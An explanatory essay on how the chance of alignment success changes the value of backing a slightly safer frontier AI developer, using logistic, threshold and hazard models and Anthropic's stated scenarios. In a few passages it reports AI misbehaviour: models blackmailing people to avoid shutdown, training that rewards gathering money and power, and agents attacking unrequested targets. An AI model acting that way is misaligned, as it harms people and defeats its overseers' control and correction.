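# How the probability of alignment success changes the value of a marginally safer AI developer

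## What does it mean for one AI developer to be marginally safer than another?

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the world's most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Many people who follow the risks of AI believe that some of these companies are more careful than others. This belief influences where engineers work and which companies donors, investors and legislators back. The value of a somewhat more careful developer depends on how much it improves the outcome, which in turn depends on how likely anyone is to make very capable AI safe at all.

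### Success and failure

Developers train a frontier model on huge amounts of text, then on feedback about its answers, rather than programming its behaviour line by line, so they find out how it behaves after training it. Alignment is the work of giving the model the goals its developers intended, or at least getting it to behave as they intended. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) explains alignment to business readers as how well a model follows its user's instructions and intentions and keeps to human values and ethics.

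People can often catch the mistakes of today's models, but this may be much harder with systems far more competent than human experts. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares the problem to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. Anyone overseeing a far abler system is in the novice's position, and if that system pursues goals that conflict with theirs, they may notice too late.

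Here, alignment success means that someone builds very capable AI and it does not cause human extinction or permanent human disempowerment by pursuing goals its makers did not intend. Alignment failure means that someone builds it and it does cause one of these outcomes in that way. Success in this narrow sense can still include disasters in which the AI does what people tell it to do, such as terrorists using a perfectly obedient model to design a pathogen, or a government using one to make itself impossible to remove. If no one ever builds very capable AI, for example because of a halt (an enforced international stop to the development of more capable frontier AI), the outcome is neither alignment success nor alignment failure.

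A person's success probability, or p, is their estimate of the chance that alignment succeeds. It depends heavily on alignment difficulty, which is how much work and care it takes to make very capable AI safe. Many people prefer to quote a "P(doom)", their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from AI, but some include misuse in that catastrophe and some count only extinction. Subtracting a P(doom) from 100% therefore gives p only if the catastrophe is defined as alignment failure.

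### A difference in probability

One AI developer is marginally safer than another if alignment success would be somewhat more likely, but not certain, with it in the lead. The leader is the developer whose models first reach the level at which a failure could not be undone. Suppose the chance of success is 60% if a developer called Hasty leads and 62% if one called Careful leads. Careful is then marginally safer, by two percentage points. Unless stated otherwise, p is the probability of success if the less careful developer leads, here 60%.

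A marginally safer developer can still be unsafe. If the two figures were 4% and 6%, Careful would be the marginally safer developer but would still most likely preside over a catastrophe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes this point about Anthropic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writing that it is possible to be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared in November 2026 that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. That verdict leaves open how Anthropic compares with its rivals, and it could be true even if Anthropic were the better company to have in the lead.

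One AI developer can be safer than another only if a developer's conduct affects the outcome. Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, holds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can see what is going on inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the view that AI development carries some fixed chance of disaster, which would mean that it makes no difference who develops it.

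A developer's reputation and formal commitments are also easy to confuse with the safety gap between developers. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and its shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan. The rise is evidence of how investors judged the news, but not of how the delay affects anyone's chance of survival. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for a stock-market listing, gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and describes a trust of financially disinterested people with the general power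 to elect a majority of the board. These commitments may well make the company more careful, but experts told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that it keeps wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. The political scientist Sarah Kreps said there that the real test would come when public benefit became costly.

Having better-behaved models today does not by itself make a developer marginally safer in the sense used here. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the LessWrong user CA23 (2026) considers the strategy deeply flawed but credits Anthropic with models that are less misaligned than OpenAI's in ordinary, present-day ways. That is some evidence of the company's care, but weaker evidence about much more capable systems. As Anthropic itself warned, a world in which alignment is nearly hopeless might look like one in which it is easy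 until very powerful AI exists.

Published safety research can be very valuable without changing the gap between developers. If Careful publishes a method that Hasty copies, the two figures might rise from 60% and 62% to 61% and 63%. Everyone is better off, but the gap is still two percentage points, so the reason to prefer Careful as leader is as strong as before.

### "Someone will build it anyway"

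If someone will build very capable AI whatever any single company does, the difference between 60% and 62% matters, though it may look minor to a person who thinks nobody should build it. By this argument, a careful company that stays out doesn't prevent the danger and leaves the lead to someone less careful, so it should take part and try to stay in front. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast."

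The argument is older than Anthropic. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. They had launched OpenAI by the end of that year. In 2021, a group of researchers left OpenAI after a dispute with its leadership and started Anthropic, saying they wanted to put safety first.

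Critics dispute different parts of the argument. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) rejects the premise that the course of AI is fixed, writing that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable" because regulation shapes what companies find it profitable to build. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the AI-risk researcher Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) describes as an excuse the companies' reasoning that they cannot stop AI development but can race more safely than the competition. He does not claim to know whether building AI in such circumstances is wrong, but he insists that anyone who does so also takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances.

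Amodei supports the premise by arguing that the recipe for powerful AI is simple and that authoritarian states would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped. These are reasons to doubt that one company's absence would stop AI, but developing AI "nearly as fast" without that company would still mean some delay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment work. For the argument to hold, the advantage of having the careful company in front must therefore be worth more than the time lost because it joined the race.

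Anthropic's founding rationale is broader than the simple argument. In 2023 Anthropic said that a major reason it exists is that safety research needs frontier models, since many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. Amodei adds that Anthropic can influence its rivals through a "race to the top", in which competitors adopt published techniques and match good practices because recruits and customers ask for them. The aim is to reduce risk from the whole industry "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic became the first major AI lab to sell shares to the public, in the largest such offering ever. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts its market value at the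 end of that day at roughly $1.75 trillion.

### Percentage points, odds and bits

A change in p can be measured in more than one way, and the choice affects how large the change looks. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. With base 2 the unit is the bit, and each doubling of the odds adds one:

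log-odds in bits = log₂ (p / (1 − p))

A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of 2 bits, because doubling 1 twice gives 4. A probability of 50% gives log-odds of zero, and lower probabilities give negative log-odds.

| Success probability | Odds of success | Log-odds (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −6.63 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −3.17 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | +3.17 |
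| 99% | 99 to 1 | +6.63 |

Going from 1% to 2% and going from 50% to 51% are both gains of one percentage point, but in log-odds the first is a gain of slightly more than one bit and the second is less than 0.06 bits. Careful's advantage over Hasty, 62% versus 60%, is about 0.12 bits. Plotting probability against log-odds gives the logistic success curve, an S-shape that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

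Percentage points are the natural unit for judging what an action achieves, because the expected value of an uncertain outcome is its value multiplied by its probability. If alignment success has a value of 1 and failure has a value of 0, the expected value of the future is p, the probability of success. One more percentage point is then worth the same whether it raises p from 1% to 2% or from 50% to 51%.

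### What support for a developer is worth

People can't choose directly between Hasty and Careful, but they can work for a developer, invest in it, buy from it, or lobby for rules that suit it. To judge any of these actions, they need to know the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the action or organisation.

An investor's decision to buy shares can make almost no difference. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 and they opened at $111.50, according to ABC News, so if any one small buyer had stayed away, another would almost certainly have bought the shares. An engineer with rare skills may make more difference, but how much still depends on whom the company would otherwise have hired and what the engineer would have done elsewhere.

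Put together, the value of supporting a marginally safer developer turns on the gap between the developers, on how much the support changes the chance that the safer one shapes the outcome, and on the side effects of the support. As a rough sum:

change in success probability = gap × change in the chance of leading + side effects

Suppose the gap is two percentage points and some large act of support raises Careful's chance of leading by one percentage point. That support lowers the chance of failure by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000. If failure meant the death of everyone alive, some eight billion people, that reduction would save 1.6 million lives in expectation. People who accept this reasoning can therefore care a great deal about small differences between companies.

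The same calculation shows that even a small side effect can outweigh the gain, because the gain is the product of two small fractions. Suppose the support also speeds up the whole field and lowers the probability of success by 0.05 percentage points no matter who leads. That loss is more than twice the gain, so the support does more harm than good.

A developer's side effects can raise or lower the chance of success. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field," and Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, some of them arguing that it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. But CA23 thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. The race to the top, if it works as Amodei describes, is also a side effect,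 because it raises the chance of success even when a rival leads. A person could therefore think the gap is tiny and still support Anthropic because of its effects on everyone else, or think the gap is large and oppose it because of those effects.

The safety gap between two developers depends on how hard alignment is. Extra care adds few percentage points to the chance of success if almost any developer would succeed, or if none could. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks great if the problems are hard but solvable with its methods; if they are much harder than that, he writes, things look grim for everyone. He also complains, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

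## Why would a small safety advantage be worth most when success is moderately likely?

A developer's care is most likely to decide the outcome when alignment is hard but not nearly hopeless. In 2023, Anthropic expected its own safety research to matter most in "intermediate scenarios", where catastrophe is plausible but enough focused work can prevent it. In optimistic scenarios, where existing techniques already largely suffice, it thought the stakes of anything it did were much lower. In pessimistic scenarios, where nobody can control a system more capable than people, it thought safety research was "unlikely to move the needle much on AI risk", and its job would be to gather evidence of the danger and warn others. The logistic model quantifies this intuition.

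### The logistic model

The model gathers everything that helps or hurts alignment into a single number, x. Good methods, time for safety work and a careful leader raise x, while a harder problem or a rushed schedule lowers it. The success probability is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where e is about 2.718. When x is zero, p is 50%. Large positive values of x bring p close to 100% and large negative values bring it close to zero, but p never quite reaches either. Rearranging the formula gives e^x = p / (1 − p), so x is the log-odds with e as the base instead of 2. One bit equals about 0.69 units of x.

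The slope of the curve is the gain in p per unit of x, for small steps. Differentiating the formula gives

dp/dx = e^(−x) / (1 + e^(−x))² = p(1 − p)

because 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is p and e^(−x) / (1 + e^(−x)) is 1 − p. Two numbers that add up to 1 have the largest product when they are equal, so the slope peaks at a p of 50%, where it is 0.25. At 1% and at 99% it is only 0.0099, about 25 times smaller.

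Careful's probability of success is 62% and Hasty's is 60%, a difference of 0.084 units of x. The slope at 60% is 0.24, so that difference adds about two percentage points (0.24 × 0.084). If Hasty's probability were 1%, the same difference in x would add less than a tenth of a percentage point.

*Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, uses the same model to compare work on humanity's survival with work on making the future go well if humanity survives. It writes the log-odds x as B + αE, where B is the baseline, E is effort and α is the change in log-odds per unit of effort. The gain from a unit of effort is α·p(1 − p). For a choice between developers, E would be the extra care the safer one takes.

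### An advantage that doubles the odds

Suppose now that Careful is much safer than Hasty, so that having it in the lead doubles the odds of success. Odds of p / (1 − p) become 2p / (1 − p), which corresponds to a probability of 2p / (1 + p). The gain is

2p / (1 + p) − p = p(1 − p) / (1 + p)

The last column of the table assumes that failure would kill all eight billion people alive.

| Success probability if Hasty leads | If Careful leads | Gain (percentage points) | Share of failure risk removed | Expected lives saved |
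|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.1% | 8 million |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 | 1% | 78 million |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 | 9% | 650 million |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 33% | 1.3 billion |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 | 47% | 380 million |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 | 50% | 40 million |
| 99.9% | 99.95% | 0.05 | 50% | 4 million |

An advantage that doubles the odds of success raises the chance of success over 30 times as much when that chance starts at 50% as when it starts at 99%. The increase is also about twice as large starting from 1% as from 99%. This is because doubling the odds almost doubles a small chance of success, which adds nearly a percentage point to 1%, but roughly halves a small chance of failure, which takes only half a percentage point off 1%.

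Doubling the odds of success raises the probability most when it starts at √2 − 1, or about 41%. It then rises to about 59%, a gain of 17.2 percentage points. The curve is steepest at 50%, so a very small improvement in the odds gains most there. But a doubling adds a whole bit of log-odds, so it gains most when it starts half a bit below 50% and ends half a bit above. A doubling that starts at 50% falls entirely on the upper half of the curve, which is already flattening.

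The starting chance of success at which a safety advantage is worth most therefore depends on the size of the advantage. The small advantage that raises a 60% chance to 62% is worth most when the starting chance is about 49%. An advantage that multiplied the odds of success by ten would be worth most at about 24%, so a very large safety advantage is worth most to people who are fairly pessimistic.

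### Yudkowsky's merchant drones

The phrase "logistic success curve" comes from *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk. In the dialogue, Amber has invested in a company building drones to buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. Its head, Mr. Topaz, has given little thought to people tricking the drones out of their money. Amber asks Coral, a computer-security expert, to give Mr. Topaz some tips, because she thinks raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be very valuable.

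Coral answers that distances on the curve are "measured in multiplicative odds, not additive percentage points". If the odds against a project are 1,000,000 to 1 and her tips improve them fivefold, they are still 200,000 to 1, and the chance of success still rounds to 0.0%. If the project started at 15%, she says, it could make a lot of sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise 15% to about 47%.

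Yudkowsky uses the curve to argue for triage, or giving up on projects that can't be saved. Amber then proposes funding a safer competitor, much as people propose backing a safer AI developer. Coral replies that this would help only if someone with rare security skills ran it. Otherwise the investors would end up with another Mr. Topaz, and any truly secure project would find it even harder to reach the market first. Her objection applies to a slightly better competitor, not a vastly better one, because moving from million-to-one odds against success to even odds takes about 20 bits. The flat part of the curve also makes harm look small. If competition made Mr. Topaz rush and cut his chance of success by a factor of ten, it would still round to 0.0%.

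The dialogue gives no evidence that projects like this face odds of a million to one. One commenter asked whether Coral could make a million such predictions and be wrong only once, and argued that a good security expert would allow for errors in her own model. This objection is about where the project sits on the curve, not the curve's shape. The position matters because if the odds against success were 100 to 1, Coral's tips would add nearly four percentage points and be well worth giving. Yudkowsky later proposed counting gains in log-odds as "dignity points", even when they barely change the probability.

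### Small gains can still save many lives

The gains at the two ends of the curve are much smaller than those in the middle, but they are still large. When success is 99% likely, doubling the odds cuts the risk of failure from 1% to about 0.5%, which would save about 40 million of eight billion lives in expectation. Even when success is only 0.1% likely, doubling the odds would save about eight million lives in expectation.

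Forethought distinguishes the rise in the probability of success from the share of the remaining risk removed. Going from 98% to 99% and going from 80% to 90% both halve the remaining risk, but the second gains ten times as many percentage points. When success is already 99% likely, halving the risk adds only half a percentage point, so Careful's advantage may sound more impressive when it is described as halving the risk.

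The model ranks uses of effort, and a low rank does not mean that a goal is unimportant. Suppose a donor could double the odds of alignment success, starting from a 99% chance, or spend the same money doubling the odds that humanity survives another equally deadly danger, starting from a 90% chance. Working on the other danger would save over nine times as many lives in expectation. But if the best alternative saved only one million lives, the donor would do about 40 times as much good by working on alignment, even with success 99% likely.

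The lives in the table are the value of replacing Hasty with Careful, but one supporter can only make that replacement more likely. A Pascal's mugging is an appeal to act on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. A participant in the discussion of *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* argues that a high P(doom) doesn't show that AI safety work isn't one, because the relevant probability is the chance that the person's own work averts the catastrophe.

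Suppose a supporter raises Careful's chance of leading by one in a thousand, with no side effects. The chance that this support averts failure is about 1 in 6,000 if p is 50%, 1 in 200,000 if p is 99%, and 1 in a million if p is 0.1%. A one-in-a-million chance still saves 8,000 lives in expectation, though some people will distrust any argument that relies on such a small probability.

### The assumption that produces the hump

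The gains in the table are largest at middle values of p because, in the model, a safer developer raises the log-odds of success by the same amount whatever the starting value of p. If the developer instead raised p by a fixed number of percentage points, the gain would be the same at every starting value.

Several models of AI races make the fixed-points assumption. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and more safety puts it further behind in the race. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster, so raising it by 0.02 adds two percentage points whether it starts at 0.01 or 0.60. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also treats safety as a probability. In its model of two rival states, the winner avoids catastrophe with probability 0.85 if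 it raced and with certainty if it paused to maximise safety. Both models are about why competitors take risks, which requires only a simple scale for safety, not a theory of how care and difficulty combine.

Medical researchers face a similar choice when they ask which patients benefit most from a treatment. Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, write that doctors generally assume a treatment removes the same share of every patient's risk, which would mean that patients at the highest risk gain most. In their own model, derived partly from the logistic curve, patients at moderate risk gain most. If a safer AI developer always removes the same share of the failure risk, it is worth most when failure is almost certain.

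Another possibility is that safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the hazard of catastrophe by the same factor at every later stage, as in the economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Gan adds up this hazard over the months in which AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every domain. If the total is H, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−H). In Gan's illustrative baseline, H is 1.39, so the chance of success is 25%. With these figures, a developer that began with about six extra months of safety research would cut H by 42% and raise the chance of success to 44%.

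The next table compares the four assumptions. Each row describes an advantage that raises a 50% chance of success to 66.7%, so all four give the same gain at 50%. The remaining figures show the gains, in percentage points, from other starting chances.

| What the safer developer does | From 1% | From 10% | From 50% | From 90% | From 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the odds | 1.0 | 8.2 | 16.7 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
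| Adds 16.7 percentage points, up to 100% | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| Removes a third of the failure risk | 33.0 | 30.0 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Cuts cumulative hazard by 42% | 5.8 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

All four assumptions give small gains when success is almost certain, because no developer can remove more risk than remains. When the chance of success starts at 1%, the gain ranges from 1 to 33 percentage points, depending on the assumption. The claim that a safer developer matters little is therefore much more secure when success is nearly certain than when failure is. The hazard assumption also makes the gain peak between the extremes, but at about a 27% chance of success, so it gives pessimists more reason to care who leads than the logistic model does.

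### Which assumption is more plausible?

The case for fixed log-odds is easiest to see in Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which models a race between developers who divide their computing power between performance and safety. A developer's safety level is its odds of avoiding disaster, and these odds grow as a power of the computing it uses for safety. With an exponent of one half, which the paper uses as an illustration, using four times as much computing for safety doubles the odds. If a harder alignment problem cuts every developer's odds by the same factor, a developer that uses four times as much computing for safety as its rival still has twice its rival's odds.

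The evidence for this formula is limited. Jensen and colleagues point to scores on some safety benchmarks that improve with computing power in roughly this way, but they note that far less research exists on safety than on performance. These benchmarks also don't measure the probability of avoiding catastrophe.

A more general reason to expect an S-shaped curve is that alignment work may fail below some unknown level of effort and succeed above it, as Cotton-Barratt assumes for problems of unknown difficulty. Because we don't know where this threshold is, our estimate of the probability of success rises smoothly with effort instead of jumping from 0 to 1. It rises fastest where the threshold is most likely to be, so extra care helps most there. The curve is exactly logistic only if our uncertainty about the threshold follows a logistic distribution.

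Assuming a fixed gain in percentage points makes sense if care prevents a kind of accident unrelated to how hard alignment is. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the outcome depends on one avoidable blunder, such as releasing a model despite a clear warning, which Hasty would make and Careful would not. Careful then adds two percentage points to the chance of success, whatever happens in the other 98% of cases. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* suggests another possible reason, which is that each doubling of the total effort spent on alignment might reduce the risk by a fixed percentage, at least over some range.

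Medical researchers can test such assumptions by comparing many trials, and they still disagree. Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, report that researchers often think a treatment's effect varies more between studies when measured in percentage points than as a ratio, which would favour ratio measures, but that others have challenged the arguments for this view. Nobody can run repeated trials of humanity building very capable AI, so we have to choose between the assumptions by reasoning about how a developer's care affects the chance of success.

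Care may also add different amounts of log-odds at different levels of difficulty. If alignment takes six months of well-understood work, a developer that does the work may succeed where one that skips it fails, so care adds many bits. If no known method works, applying the known methods more carefully may add almost nothing. Forethought warns that α varies enormously between problems and can vary within one. Careful would have to multiply the odds by about 21 to gain as much from a 1% chance of success as it gains by doubling the odds from 50%. A pessimist who values a safer leader that much needs some reason to think that care multiplies the odds by far more when alignment is hard, or that it doesn't work by multiplying the odds at all.

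## Is a single overall probability enough to tell what a safer developer is worth?

An overall probability of success is an average over how hard alignment could be, from very easy to impossible. Two people with very different beliefs about the difficulty can reach the same average, but they should then value a safer developer very differently.

### The threshold model

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Global Priorities Project, 2014) uses D for the unknown amount of effort needed to solve a problem. For alignment, D is the alignment difficulty, and the leading developer succeeds if it puts in at least that much work and care before its models become too capable to correct.

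Suppose Hasty would put in 100 units and Careful 120. If D is 70, both succeed, and if D is 500, both fail. Who leads matters only if D is between 100 and 120, because then Careful succeeds where Hasty would have failed. The gap between the two developers' chances of success is the probability that D falls in that range.

The success probability if Hasty leads, p, is the chance that D is 100 or less. We can't infer from p how much of the remaining probability lies just above 100. Someone who puts p at 60% could give the range from 100 to 120 a probability of 20%, 2%, or almost nothing. To find out how much they should value a safer developer, it would be better to ask how likely they think it is that alignment needs slightly more care than an ordinary developer would take.

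### Why two people at 50% can disagree

Ana and Ben both think alignment has a 50% chance of success if Hasty leads. Ana expects alignment to be moderately difficult, so that success and failure are both realistic outcomes. Ben thinks alignment is equally likely to be nearly trivial, with a 99.9% chance of success, or nearly impossible, with a 0.1% chance.

Suppose having Careful in the lead would double the odds of success no matter how hard alignment is. Ana's 50% becomes 66.7%, a gain of 16.7 percentage points. Ben's 99.9% becomes 99.95% and his 0.1% becomes 0.2%, so his average gain is about 0.07 points, less than 1/200 of Ana's.

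Chloe is much more pessimistic than Ana or Ben. She puts 20% probability on a middling world like Ana's and 80% on worlds where failure is certain, so her overall probability of success is 10%. She still gains 3.3 points from having Careful in the lead, over 40 times as much as Ben. Dan's overall probability is also 10%, but he thinks the problem is hard enough to leave a one-in-ten chance.

| Person | Belief | Overall success probability | Gain from doubling the odds (percentage points) |
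|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Middling difficulty | 50% | 16.7 |
| Ben | Half nearly trivial, half nearly impossible | 50% | 0.07 |
| Chloe | One fifth middling, four fifths hopeless | 10% | 3.3 |
| Dan | Hard, with a 10% chance | 10% | 8.2 |

If a safer leader multiplies the odds by the same factor in every world, then spreading belief over different worlds can only lower the expected gain. For a very small advantage, the gain per unit of log-odds (with e as the base) is

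p(1 − p) − variance

where p is the overall success probability and the variance is the average squared distance between p and the success probability in each world. Ana's variance is zero, so she gets the full 0.25. Ben's is 0.249, which leaves him with 0.001. A gain worked out from the overall probability alone is therefore the most a person can expect, and it may be a great overestimate.

Chloe can judge a safer leader entirely by the middling worlds, to which she gives a one-in-five probability, because the choice of leader changes nothing in the hopeless worlds. She can't judge every action this way, since an action that helps in the middling worlds may do damage in the others. Yudkowsky warns against the habit of planning only for hopeful worlds.

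### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios reflect a similar spread of belief. In 2023 Anthropic chose not to commit to one scenario and planned different work for each.

In the optimistic scenario, existing methods would largely be enough. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and Constitutional AI, in which a model evaluates answers against written principles. Anthropic expected that in this scenario its alignment research would mostly bring useful AI sooner and reduce near-term harms, and that it might turn to helping policymakers with problems such as shifts in international power.

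The intermediate scenario covers a wide range of difficulty. At the easier end, developers could make a lot of progress by refining Constitutional AI. At the harder end, the best hope might be mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internals to work out what it is doing. Anthropic's main contribution in this scenario would be to find safe ways to train powerful models and get others to use them.

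Anthropic thought nobody should build very advanced AI in the pessimistic scenario. If the situation were only nearly that bad, it thought the right response might be to halt AI progress while people worked on safety. Anthropic published no official probabilities, but one of its researchers said at the time that views inside the company averaged out to a roughly even spread over the possibilities.

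Work in such a portfolio that suits an easy world can do harm in a hard one. For example, training larger models quickly to study them is fairly harmless if alignment is easy, but it uses up time that safety research needs if alignment is very hard or dangerous abilities appear abruptly. Suppose Careful's presence in the race adds two percentage points to the chance of success in a middling world but halves the odds in a hard world, cutting a 10% chance to 5.3%. Careful should then take part only if the middling world is at least 2.4 times as probable as the hard one. If alignment is impossible, p is zero either way, so it doesn't capture the harm, which is a lower chance that people stop in time.

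Spreading belief evenly across scenarios also makes a company's strategy hard to criticise, because the company can answer an objection based on one scenario by pointing to another. And if several careful groups each estimate the difficulty of alignment, those that underestimate it are the most likely to decide that joining the race is worth it.

Anthropic said it would try to find out which scenario is real. It wanted better techniques for making models safe and better ways of telling how safe they are. If the techniques failed, that would be a sign of a pessimistic scenario, and the measurements could convince other people. Anthropic also said it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. It planned to commit publicly to training models beyond certain capability levels only if they could meet safety standards.

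This plan reduces the harm only if the evidence arrives in time and people act on it. Anthropic conceded that the signs might be "sudden and hard to spot", and it may have learned little from early models. Ball (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei now says studying alignment risks in the models of 2023 felt like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

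### What Anthropic's researchers have said since

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a chart of how hard alignment might be. Its scale runs from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo moon programme and P versus NP in between. (P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.) Curves on the chart show how likely different camps, including Anthropic, think each level of difficulty is.

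Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, used the chart in his November 2025 essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He considers current models "pretty well aligned". If developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, he places alignment in the trivial or steam-engine range and doesn't expect them to fail. But he thinks Apollo-level difficulty is still very possible and sees little evidence against it. He is somewhat sceptical that the problem is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks it could come close. His view remains near the Anthropic curve.

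Hubinger's reason is that developers have so far faced only the easy versions of the main problems. People can still read what a model has done and judge it. When models have misbehaved, they have often written out their bad reasoning in plain words.

In early 2024 he had estimated the chance that each of three sources of misalignment would be catastrophic. He gave 5–10% to pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. He gave 10–15% to later training that accidentally selects a misaligned character, and 20–25% to training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, where gathering money and power helps a model succeed. By late 2025 he had cut the figure for pre-training to 1–5%, but most of the good news had concerned this source, which he considered the least dangerous. Training on long tasks still worried him most, and developers had done little of it.

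His colleague Jan Leike was more hopeful in early 2026, writing in *Alignment is not solved* that he had never been so optimistic about alignment. He pointed to automated audits, in which one AI model tries to make another misbehave and a third judges the result. Anthropic's models improved a great deal on these audits over six months of 2025, and simple changes to training nearly eliminated agentic misalignment, such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. But he described this as alignment "on easy mode". He wrote that the problem of aligning systems whose actions people can't understand was still unsolved, and that research on overseeing tasks with no clear right answer had made little progress in 2025.

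Leike is optimistic because he thinks people need only build an AI system that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they can trust to do it. He argues that if humans could eventually work out how to align a superintelligence, so could that system. In the threshold model, such a system would leave D unchanged but let a developer put in far more effort. Hubinger also likes the plan but warns that aligning the automated researcher may require solving some of the hard problems first, and that a race may leave too little time for its work. A commenter on Leike's post adds that copies of one model, or of a few closely related ones, would tend to make the same mistakes. If so, a thousand automated researchers would make much less progress than a thousand independent people.

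Events later in 2026 made Anthropic's leadership more cautious. Amodei wrote in September that he had become convinced over the previous few months that developers must slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". According to Ball, Amodei's two reasons were that AI systems were playing a growing part in building their successors and that a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. That same month, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger replied that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*.

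Amodei still rejects fatalism, and in January 2026 he called the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". It could be self-fulfilling in the threshold model, because people who think D is out of reach may put in less effort and miss a threshold they could have met. Amodei believes that a developer who works well can reach D, which Mowshowitz calls his "operational excellence theory of alignment". On that view, the choice of developer is very important.

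A careful leading developer's extra safety work is worth most to people who expect alignment to be like the Apollo programme, which succeeded through a huge amount of money and engineering. If alignment is more like P versus NP, it may need a new idea, and 20% more of the usual safety work is unlikely to produce one. In that case, a developer's willingness to hold its models back could matter more than the quality of its research.

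### If nobody knows even the rough difficulty

Cotton-Barratt focuses mainly on problems so unfamiliar that we can't guess their difficulty even to within a factor of ten. As a rough test, he suggests that no tenfold range of difficulty should have more than a 30% chance of containing D. If we are this uncertain, our probability must be spread fairly evenly over a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same distance.

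He therefore suggests treating it as exactly flat between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest y. This is a log-uniform prior. The chance that an effort of z is enough is then

P(success) = log(z / x) / log(y / x)

for any z between x and y. Doubling z always adds log 2 / log(y / x), whatever the starting point. If D could be anywhere from 10 to 10,000 units, each doubling of effort adds 10 percentage points.

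If Hasty puts in 100 units of effort, the chance of success is 33%, and Careful's 120 units would raise it by 2.6 percentage points. If Hasty puts in 1,000 units and Careful 1,200, the chance starts at 67% and again rises by 2.6 points. The gain is no larger at probabilities in between. Within the plausible range, extra care is worth the same to a pessimist as to an optimist, provided that it increases effort by the same proportion.

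This weakens the claim that a small safety advantage matters most at moderate probabilities. The logistic curve has a hump because it corresponds to a belief that the difficulty of alignment is probably near one level. Someone with no idea of that level has no reason to expect a hump, and it makes more sense for them to assume that a safer developer adds a fixed number of percentage points.

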